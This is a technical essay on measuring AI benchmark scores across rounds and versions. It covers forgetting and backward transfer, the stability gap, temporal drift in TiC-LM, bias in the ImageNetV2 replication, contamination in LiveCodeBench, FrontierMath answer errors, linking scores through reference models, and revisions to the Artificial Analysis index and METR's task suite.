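The hate-speech project on Dynabench produced a matrix of this kind. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues trained 20 annotators to write hateful and harmless entries that a model would misclassify. Each round added about 10,000 entries. From round 2 on, half were small edits that reversed an entry's label, for example by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council.

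Every target model was a version of RoBERTa. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs. About half of each test set came from annotators with no entries in the training data.

| Target model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of round 1 | 11 older datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Target of round 2 | The same, plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
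| Target of round 3 | The same, plus round 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Target of round 4 | The same, plus round 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

In this matrix, the diagonal holds scores from before training on the round, because annotators attacked each model before the researchers used their entries to train the next one. Putting these scores straight into the formula for backward transfer gives about +19, mostly because the second model learned round 1 for the first time. A proper measurement starts one row lower, with the first model trained on each round. The score on round 1 then rises from 90.2 to 92.0 and the score on round 2 from 77.1 to 78.0, an average gain of 1.4 points. Mean forgetting on those two rounds is −0.8. Both figures are about as small as the variation between training runs, so the matrix shows no clear gain or loss on old rounds.

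Kiela and colleagues claim that later models did best on every round, which is true if "later" covers the last two models. The newest model leads the other target models on rounds 1, 2 and 4. The model before it leads by about one point on round 3, even though that is the only round that the newest model trained on and its predecessor did not.

The training mix may explain this, because it gave the last model little opportunity to learn from round 3. Vidgen and colleagues chose how often to repeat each round's data by checking which mix worked best. They repeated the round 2 data a hundred times and included the round 3 data once. By a rough count, round 2 made up about 60% of the last model's training data and round 3 less than 1%.

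For comparison with these cumulative models, Vidgen and colleagues also trained a model on round 4 alone. It scored 72.3 on round 1, almost 20 points below the last target model. The gap gives a rough idea of how much a model could lose if researchers retrained it only on the newest data, though it doesn't measure forgetting directly, because the round 4 model never trained on round 1.

An average over a whole test can also hide a loss on one kind of item. Vidgen and colleagues ran their models on HateCheck, a fixed set of 3,728 short test cases. The second target model classified 91% of the hateful cases correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones. Its overall score was much higher than its predecessor's, even though it did worse on harmless cases. A website that used it would have caught more abuse but removed more innocent posts. The last model classified 95% of the hateful cases and 93%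 of the harmless ones correctly, although some of its training data targeted the same known weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

### Losses that appear only during training

The matrices so far have one row per round, so they show how a model performs after it finishes training on each round. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out that researchers can add rows by testing more often. Each column then becomes a learning curve for one round.

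De Lange and colleagues tested small image classifiers after every training step and found large temporary losses in accuracy. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object in 20 tasks of five kinds each. To limit forgetting, they used experience replay, storing a small sample of old images and mixing some into each batch of new ones.

Tested in the usual way, after the last task, the network had an average accuracy of 32.9%. The researchers then found the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any step since the network had learned it. The average of these minimums was 0.5%, so the network had at some point lost almost everything it knew about a typical old task. They combine this average with the accuracy on the current task into a worst-case accuracy:

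WC-ACC = (1/k) × accuracy on task k + (1 − 1/k) × average minimum on earlier tasks.

This came to 4.1%. It is a lower limit because the network may not have reached its minimum on every task at the same time.

De Lange and colleagues call the sudden drop and partial recovery the stability gap. They explain it through the gradients, which determine how each training step changes the network. When a new task begins, the network still gets most of the stored old images right, so those images produce almost no gradient. The first steps therefore depend almost entirely on the new images and damage what the network had learned. As the network makes more errors on the old images, their gradient grows, and the network learns them again. By this account, replay works partly by repairing the damage rather than preventing it.

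Methods that penalise changes to the network have the same weakness. At the first step on a new task, the network has not changed yet, so the penalty is zero.

The gap was larger when consecutive tasks differed more. In another experiment, the network learned handwritten digits in three tasks, and the researchers rotated the digits further for each task. When they increased the rotation per task from 10 to 80 degrees, the average accuracy at the end fell by only 6.6 points, but the average minimum fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

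A temporary drop matters if people use the model while it is still learning, or if a team stops training early to save money. A company that retrains a model privately and releases only the finished version can ignore it. These experiments used small image networks, so we can't tell from them how deep the drop would be in a large language model.

Testing after every step takes a lot of computation. De Lange and colleagues reduced it by using only 1,000 items per task. Testing every 1,000 steps missed part of the drop, giving an average minimum accuracy of 3.6% instead of 0.5%.

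### Rounds ordered by time

In adversarial collection, each round depends on the weaknesses of a particular model. If rounds are instead defined by date, the matrix can show how well a model keeps up with changes in ordinary text and how much of the older text it can still predict.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built such a matrix from 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on the earliest month, then updated it month by month using only text released up to that point. After each update, they could test it on held-out pages from every month, past or future.

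Some months are harder to predict than others, so the researchers subtract the loss of a reference model, which they trained from scratch on all 114 months:

regret(i, j) = loss of version i on month j − loss of the reference model on month j.

They average the regret separately for months before, at and after each version's latest training month. They call the average for the earlier months "backward transfer". Unlike the measure of that name that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined, it covers all versions, not just the last, and compares them with the reference model instead of their own earlier scores. Lower is better, and zero means the versions match the reference on average.

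The table gives results for a total budget of 440 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the runs with "smaller steps", the researchers also reduced the maximum size of the training steps from month to month. The last row shows seven models that they trained from scratch about every two years, using 1.16 trillion tokens in all.

| Method | Older months | Current month | Later months |
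|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, smaller steps | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half new data, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new data, half old, smaller steps | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal amounts from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training only on new data gave the best results on the current month and the most forgetting. The regret of 0.082 means the model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, was about 8.5% higher than the reference model's. Replaying old data, with half of each month's budget spread evenly over all earlier months, removed nearly all of this regret. With both replay and smaller steps, the updated model roughly matched the retrained series on older months and did better on current and later ones, using 62% less computation.

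More replay did not always help. When each update drew equally on every month so far, the newest of the 114 months made up less than 1% of the final update, and the model did worse on current text. Methods that changed only the training objective reduced forgetting less than replay did. Penalizing changes to weights that mattered for older months reduced the regret on those months to 0.055, and penalizing changes to the model's outputs made no difference.

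Li and colleagues also found that forgetting old web pages is sometimes harmless or even useful. Replaying old pages as half of the training data raised the regret on older months from −0.020 to 0.020 for the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library that came out in 2016. The test covered only PyTorch versions from 2021 or later, and much of the replayed text came from before the library existed. The same replay reduced the regret from 0.048 to zero on questions from a mathematics forum, where old material stays relevant. Replay made less difference to facts on Wikipedia, probably because later web pages repeat many of them.

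A static benchmark would have missed most of this forgetting. Compared with training on new data only, half replay cut the final model's regret on older months by more than 90%, but raised its average score on 22 standard tasks only from 49.6% to 50.1%. Repeated runs varied by about 0.3 points. The standard tasks may not depend much on what the model had forgotten.

Li and colleagues measured change over time only by how well the models predicted text, because accuracy scores were too noisy for models of this size. No method of updating beat retraining from scratch on every test. A model with one billion parameters forgot slightly more than the larger one, but two sizes are too few to predict how a frontier model would behave.

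### Training on recent data

A model may do badly on old text because it has forgotten it or because it never learned it. Thomas and colleagues trained 411-million-parameter models from scratch, each on a single year of text. Each model's excess loss on other years therefore shows the effect of never having learned that text, without any forgetting.

This loss was larger on later years than on earlier ones, probably because people still write about the past and a new crawl of the web picks up many old pages, while a page from 2015 can't discuss the events of 2020. In the TiC-LM table, regret was likewise larger on later months than on older ones, even with no replay. A model that trains only on new text will keep some ability to predict old text just because the two overlap.

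Training only on recent data might work best if recent text most closely resembles future text. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all data up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of that data, and tested both on text from the following year. Using only recent data usually gave better results on general web text and on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, but had no clear advantage on arXiv.

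They found similar differences when they trained finished models further on scientific text from a single year. Text from the most recent year always worked best for PubMed, but it worked best for arXiv in only 12 of 18 cases. In a third experiment, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on labelled examples of software vulnerabilities, selected within a fixed budget. Choosing examples from only the latest year, instead of from all earlier years, improved accuracy on the following year by 2.6 points on average.

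All three comparisons score models only on the following year, so they favour recent data by design and don't show what a model lost on older material. A hospital that needs to read 20-year-old records would also want the left side of the matrix. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling old data less often as it ages, rather than discarding it, and testing the mix on recent text from the field where people will use the model. In their experiments with general and scientific text, testing on the latest year identified the better of the two training sets 97% of the time.

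### What reduces forgetting in language models

Developers now often fine-tune language models, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. Researchers who study this usually compare the model's scores on a range of older benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, which in effect gives them a matrix with two rows.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else supplies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, using instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic tasks. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did as well or better on the new task.

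A fair comparison has to account for how much each method learns, since a model that has hardly changed will have forgotten little. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models on the same prompts, with different settings for each method. For each method, it then identified the models that had forgotten least at a given level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older abilities.

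Both papers attribute the advantage to training the model on its own answers, known as on-policy data. These answers are already fairly likely under the old model, so training can favour the good ones without changing the model much. Answers from another source may be very unlikely under the old model, and learning them can require larger changes. *RL's Razor* reports that forgetting could be predicted from the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old one's.

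Adding a penalty on this divergence may not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested whether the penalty that reinforcement learning often includes protects against forgetting, and found that the on-policy data provided the protection instead. The failure of the output penalty in TiC-LM is consistent with this, although that experiment concerned pretraining. Chen and colleagues also suggest training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, which takes less compute.

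*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) qualifies these findings. It compared the two methods on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the old model's internal structure and abilities but learned the new task more slowly. KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting. The comparison covered one small model and one task, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results, but it suggests that less forgetting can come with slower learning.

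*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying some of the original pretraining data during fine-tuning also greatly reduced forgetting, both in models fresh from pretraining and in models that could already follow instructions. Training in very small steps reduces forgetting too, but it takes many more steps. With replay, the researchers could train in large steps without significant forgetting.

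Many people who fine-tune a model can't replay its pretraining data because they don't have it. The paper's solution is to have the model generate text before fine-tuning and replay that instead, since this text approximates what the model learned from. Replay is probably the safest first choice, because it has worked in both pretraining and fine-tuning and doesn't need a way to score answers. However, the TiC-LM results suggest that not everything should be replayed equally when the subject changes quickly.

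### Improvement over successive tasks

Experience with later tasks can also make a system better at earlier ones, and the same matrix can measure this improvement.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested how learning new tasks affects performance on old ones, using a sequence of 20 tasks. Each task had 1,000 handwritten digits, all rotated by the same angle, and the angle differed between tasks. Their method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), stores some examples from each task. Before each training step, it checks whether the step would increase the error on any old task's stored examples. If so, it replaces the step with the closest one that would not. GEM allows steps that reduce the error on old tasks, so scores on those tasks can rise.

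| Method | Average accuracy, one pass | Backward transfer, one pass | Average accuracy, five passes | Backward transfer, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, tasks in order | 53% | −8 | 43% | −40 |
| A separate small network for each task | 56% | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| GEM | 86% | +5 | 89% | −2 |

With one pass through the data, GEM's scores on old tasks rose by an average of five points as it learned later ones. With five passes, they fell slightly, perhaps because the network had already learned each task so well that later tasks had little to add. The separate networks each stopped training after their own task, so their scores on it neither fell nor rose. Their accuracy was much lower than GEM's.

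Systems built on language models can improve without retraining. For example, a program can save notes on past tasks and the feedback it received, and add the relevant notes to the model's next prompt. Tests such as LLM-Evolve measure whether these systems improve over a series of tasks. The main difficulty in designing such a test is that later tasks may happen to be easier.

Suppose a system solves 60% of the first 50 tasks and 70% of the next 50. When researchers rerun the same tasks in the same order but erase the system's notes after each one, it solves 60% and 66%. The notes account for only about four points of the ten-point gain. With 50 tasks in each half, that four-point difference could easily be chance, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with the tasks in many different orders.

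A system's notes can also make it worse at older tasks. If it saves a shortcut that works for recent tasks, it may apply the shortcut to an older kind of task where the shortcut fails. To detect this, researchers can save a copy of the notes at regular intervals, such as every ten tasks, and run the system with each copy on a fixed set of test tasks from each stage. Each copy gets its own row in the score matrix, even though the model's weights never change.

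## Why a score changes from one round to the next

A fixed model can score lower on a new round for several reasons. The table lists seven explanations and a check for each.

| Explanation for the lower score | Check |
|---|---|
| The new items are harder | Have similar people answer both rounds under the same conditions |
| The new items cover different topics | Compare scores topic by topic |
| Some right answers have changed | Answer a sample of the old items again, as of today |
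| Some reference answers are wrong | Have experts audit a random sample from each round |
| The older round leaked into the training data | Compare items from before and after the training cutoff |
| Researchers tuned their models to the older test | See whether newer models lose more than older ones |
| Sampling error | Calculate the standard error of the difference |

Sampling error is the cheapest to check. If a model scores p₁ on n₁ items and p₂ on n₂ other items, the standard error of the difference is

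√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

With 200 items in each round, a drop from 80% to 70% has a standard error of 4.3 points, so it is probably real. With 50 items in each round, the standard error is 8.6 points, and the same drop could easily be due to chance.

A change in the mix of topics can lower a score even if the model's accuracy on each topic stays the same. Suppose a model answers 90% of algebra questions and 70% of geometry questions correctly. It will score 80% on a round with equal numbers of each, but 75% on a round that is three-quarters geometry. Weighting the two topics equally in both rounds removes the drop.

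If people also do worse on the new round, say 88% instead of 95%, then its items are harder or more of its reference answers are wrong. An audit can separate these two causes. Experts work through a random sample of items from both rounds, without knowing which round each item came from, and count the wrong reference answers. They should separately count answers that concept shift has made out of date.

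An old model can help check for contamination, because a model whose training data end before either round appeared can't have trained on the items. If it loses as many points as newer models, contamination is probably not the main cause of the drop. Researchers should run the old model on both rounds with the same prompts and software, because a change of method can also affect the scores, as may have happened in SWE-rebench's February round.

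### ImageNetV2

Several of these explanations can apply at once. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. Researchers had chosen and adjusted their models on the same test images for almost ten years, and Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether the models would do as well on new ones.

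They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They again took photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, that were uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a grid of 48 images with the name and definition of a class, and selected the images that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, which roughly indicates how easy the image is to recognise.

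Each grid also included some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for the old test images. For each class, they chose ten new images with a similar spread of frequencies. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range. The researchers then checked the chosen images and removed any with wrong labels.

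Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 points. The table shows some of the models, from the best of 2018 to a method that predates modern neural networks.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
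| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 65 | 65 |

The ranking barely changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Let L_S be a model's error on the original test and L_D its error on the whole population of images that the test came from. L_S′ and L_D′ are the same quantities for the new test. Then

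L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first part, the adaptivity gap, comes from tuning models to the original test images. Contamination would also add to this gap. The second part, the distribution gap, comes from differences between the two populations, such as harder images or different topics. The third part is sampling error on the new test. With 10,000 images, a score has a 95% margin of error of at most one point, so sampling error could not explain the drop.

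Nobody can observe L_D or L_D′ directly, so one model's scores cannot separate the first two parts, but the pattern across many models gives a clue. Each extra point on the original test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the best models tended to lose slightly less. If tuning on the original test had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because they came after more years of that tuning.

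The team had found the same pattern on a smaller image test, CIFAR-10. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported drops of 4 to 10 points, and the team judged that tuning was probably not the cause. When they repeated the work with more models in 2019, the drops were 3 to 15 points and the slope was about 1.7.

This argument does not rule out every kind of tuning. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might make all models' scores drop by about the same number of points, which would not affect the slope.

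The researchers found stronger evidence for the distribution gap by making two more test sets from the same pool of new photographs. All three sets had correct labels and differed only in how they used the selection frequencies.

| How the researchers chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change from original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
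| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The selection rule alone moved the average score by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks that came after AlexNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though the matched set should have been about as easy as the original, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. They suspected small differences in how people had annotated the two sets.

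Equal human scores do not guarantee that two rounds are equally hard for models. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones, even among the images that were hardest for the models.

### Noise in the selection of images

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason the matching had failed. With only about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequency was noisy, and the noise affected the two sets of images differently.

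As a simplified example, suppose that 95% of people would select a clear image and 60% would select a doubtful one. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet's images are clear, because they had already passed through a filter, compared with 30% of the new candidates from Flickr. Among the images that exactly eight out of ten workers selected, Bayes' rule implies that about 85% of the ImageNet images are clear, but only 21% of the Flickr images are. On average, about 90% of people would select these ImageNet images and 67% would select these Flickr images, even though both groups have the same measured frequency of 0.8.

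Because the measured frequencies are noisy, matching on them tends to pair clear ImageNet images whose frequency came out too low with doubtful Flickr images whose frequency came out too high. More workers per image would shrink this bias, but no finite number would remove it.

Recht and colleagues used the same measurements to choose the images and to check that the average selection frequencies matched, so they could not see the problem. Engstrom and colleagues collected about 40 new judgements for each image and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones.

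Both averages were much higher than before, probably because the second team paid workers more and hired only those with a good record. This change is unlikely to have caused the gap between the two sets, since their images appeared together in the same grids and workers could not tell which set an image came from. The bias also showed up in the original judgements. When Engstrom and colleagues chose images using five workers' judgements and checked the frequency using the remaining judgements, the first five had overestimated it by two to three points. Repeating the original matching with five workers instead of ten increased the average drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points.

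The team then estimated how models would have scored if the new images had been as easy to recognise as the old ones, by giving more weight to new images with high frequencies. Even 40 judgements leave some noise, so they also tried two corrections. The jackknife estimates the remaining bias from how the result changes when each worker is left out in turn. The other correction fits a statistical model of the true frequencies.

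| Method | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Weighting by the new frequencies | 5.7 points |
| Weighting plus jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, the failed matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. Models did make more mistakes on the new images because those images were harder, but most of the drop came from how the researchers chose the images rather than from a weakness that would appear on any new set.

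The adjustment also weakens the argument against tuning as an explanation for the drop. The slope fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer clear evidence that better models lose less. There is still no sign that they lose more, but the remaining 3.6 points could include a loss from tuning that affects all models equally.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest other causes for the remainder. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise that the statistical model doesn't account for. Workers' idea of what counts as, say, a throne may also have changed over the years. The new images had to satisfy only today's workers, while the original images had to satisfy workers both then and now, so the new images may be less typical examples.

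Researchers who repeat a test can avoid part of this problem with little extra effort by using one set of judgements to choose the items and a separate set to check that the rounds match.

### Problems published before and after a training cutoff

To look for contamination, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded the date of each contest. A model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the share that pass all the tests.

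Several models did much worse on problems published after a certain date. The clearest case was a 33-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, which released its models around September 2023. Before it was trained to follow instructions, this model solved about 60% of the May problems from LeetCode, one of the contest sites, and almost none of the September ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its stated training cutoff. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

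The timing and the scores of other models both suggest contamination. If LeetCode's problems had become harder in September, every model should have done worse, but GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop. DeepSeek's researchers had also noticed unusually high scores on the July and August contests and mentioned contamination as a possibility.

The comparison uses only scores and dates, so it cannot prove contamination. The newer problems may differ from the older ones in a way that hurt some models more than others. For example, if DeepSeek's model had learned a style of problem that LeetCode stopped using, its score would drop even if it had never seen a test item. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder, another contest site, were fairly stable. DeepSeek may have trained on LeetCode problems and not AtCoder problems, but something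 else about LeetCode could also explain the difference.

Sampling error matters for the smaller drops. LeetCode supplied 235 of the problems, about 18 a month, so a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. A fall from 60% to almost zero is too large to be chance, but Codestral's eight-point drop is slightly less than two standard errors, even if its figures cover all 511 problems, spread evenly over the months.

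A steady score doesn't prove that a model is free of contamination either. Claude 3's training data ran to August 2023, so it could have included the first few months of problems. The data may not have contained those problems, or training on them may not have raised the model's score.

Searching the training data would be more direct, but it has its own difficulties, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*. Many developers keep their training data private. Where the data are available, a search for exact matches misses reworded items, and researchers disagree about whether training on a reworded item counts as contamination.

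The comparison also needs new problems. *USA*, a 2026 paper on training language agents, notes that researchers usually test on a recent window of problems to reduce the risk of overlap with training data. The paper uses LiveCodeBench's sixth release, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. If a model's training cutoff is later than April 2025, any of those problems could have been in its training data.

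### Wrong reference answers in FrontierMath

Correcting mistakes in a benchmark can change every model's score at once. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems that expert mathematicians write for Epoch AI, a research institute. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review.

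The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 295 in the first three tiers and 43 in the fourth.

Suppose a third of the reference answers are wrong and a model never gives the same wrong answer. A model that can solve 60% of the problems will score 40%, and one that can solve 45% will score 30%. The ranking is still correct, but both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 10. A perfect model would score only 67%, so the benchmark would seem to have plenty of room for improvement when none was left.

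The real correction had a similar effect. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI also reran some earlier models on the new version, so readers can compare them directly with newer ones. Without such reruns, a reader comparing an older model's version 1 score with a newer model's version 2 score would mistake part of the correction for progress.

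A stable ranking therefore does not mean that a test's answers are correct. Errors can survive for so long partly because people have little reason to check the answers when a benchmark ranks models plausibly.

### Linking scores through a reference model

Often one model has a score only on the first round and another only on the second. The two scores can still be compared if a third model, the reference model, has scores on both rounds. The change in the reference model's score estimates how much harder the second round is.

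| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 58% |
| A | 75% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 68% |

B's score is seven points lower than A's, but B took the harder test. The simplest correction is to add the 12 points that the reference model lost, which gives B 80% on round 1's scale. This method fails near the top of the scale, where a model with 95% would end up with 107%. Working in log-odds avoids the problem. The log-odds of a score p are

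logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

For the reference model, logit(0.70) = 0.847 and logit(0.58) = 0.323, so round 2 is harder by 0.524. B's score on round 2 has log-odds of logit(0.68) = 0.754. Adding the difference gives 1.278, and converting this back to a percentage gives

B on round 1's scale = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.278)) ≈ 78%.

B is therefore about three points above A. This lead could be due to chance, because it depends on four scores that each have sampling error. With 1,000 items in each round and independent errors, the lead is only about 1.3 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because models that answer the same items tend to get the same ones wrong.

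#### The assumption behind the link

The calculation assumes that the items became harder by the same amount, in log-odds, for all models. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model of test scores that shows when something like this would hold. Each AI model j has a skill s_j and each item has a difficulty τ. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a round follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on that round is

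accuracy = Φ[(s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)].

Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies puts them on what statisticians call a probit scale, which is very similar to log-odds. On this scale, a model's two scores lie on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on round 2) = u × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on round 1) + v,

where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

If the difficulties are equally spread in both rounds, then u = 1 and every model moves by the same amount v, so one reference model is enough. In the worked example, the probit scale gives B 78.5%, almost the same as log-odds. If the spread changes, u is not 1, and researchers need at least two reference models with different levels of skill to estimate the line. Recht and colleagues present this as one way a straight line could arise and don't claim that it is the true explanation of their results.

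Their data can be used to test the method, because every model was scored on both the old and the new tests. On CIFAR-10, an early network called cuda-convnet scored 88.5% on the old images and 77.5% on the new ones, a drop of 11 points. The best model scored 95.5% on the new images. With cuda-convnet as the reference, adding those 11 points back would give the best model an impossible 106.5% on the old test. The log-odds method gives 97.9%, and the model's actual score was 98.4%.

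On ImageNet, the drop in points was nearly constant, so log-odds had no advantage. With ResNet-152 as the reference, the method estimates PNASNet's score on the original test at 82.2%, compared with an actual score of 82.9%. For the much weaker AlexNet, it estimates 58.3%, compared with an actual 56.5%. A reference model about as strong as the models being compared is safer.

#### When the link breaks

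Adversarial selection breaks the assumption that a change in difficulty between rounds affects all models equally. When BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored 73.8% on round 1 and 48.9% on round 2. With RoBERTa as the reference, BERT's 48.3% on round 2 corresponds to about 73% on round 1, but BERT actually scored 57.4%. The estimate is 16 points too high because BERT was the target of round 1 and RoBERTa the target of round 2.

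Contamination also breaks the assumption. Suppose the reference model in the worked example had trained on some of the round 1 items, and would have scored 65% instead of 70% without them. The estimated increase in difficulty would then fall from 0.524 to 0.296, and B would be at 74% on round 1's scale, just below A instead of above it.

Such problems are easier to spot with several reference models from different developers. If all the models' scores change by about the same amount in log-odds, the link is probably sound. If one model's score changes much more than the rest, that model may have been a target or may have trained on the older items. If the changes vary widely across models, the two rounds measure different mixtures of skills, and no single adjustment will convert one score into the other.

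### Revised indexes and task suites

Two widely followed measures of AI progress changed content in 2026. Both publishers then reran at least some of the same models, which shows how much a revision can change a score.

The company Artificial Analysis combines about ten tests into a single Intelligence Index. On 3 September 2026, Willison (2026) quoted its first score for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, which was 61. This was level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The company revised the index twice over the next few days. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53, tied with Fable 5.1 for first place and six points ahead of Sol.

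| Model | Index on 3 September | Index on 9 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Astra's score fell within a week because the index had changed, though the two scores alone could suggest that Astra had become worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the first revision dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that models had saturated, and added two tests of office work with long documents. It also corrected errors in another test's answer key and raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%. The second revision, version 4.3, introduced a harder version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and replaced a banking test with one on automating business tasks.

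These changes suited Astra better than the other two models. It scored 59.1% on the new Terminal-Bench, compared with 52.0% for Fable 5.1 and 39.9% for Sol. The test makes up a tenth of the index, so it accounts for almost two points of Astra's six-point lead over Sol.

Linking the two versions of the index through a reference model would have failed here. With either Sol or Fable 5.1 as the reference, Astra's 53 on the revised index converts to about 66 on the old one, but it actually scored 61. The revision changed which skills counted, so the tests did not become harder by the same amount for every model. Artificial Analysis argues that the new version is closer to real use and harder for developers to game, which may well be true. Neither score is wrong, but each means little without the version number.

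In January, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, revised how it measures a model's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also updated 53 others, often because the description was confusing or the scoring had errors. The table gives the time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

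| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |

The change for Opus 4.5 is small compared with its confidence interval. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so the interval's upper limit was about 21 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's view that this limit was probably noise. With 31 such tasks in the new suite, the upper limit fell to about 12 hours.

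METR had also moved to new testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. The increase to 320 minutes must therefore come from the tasks or from chance, not from the software. The new software raised the estimates for some of the five models and lowered them for others. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

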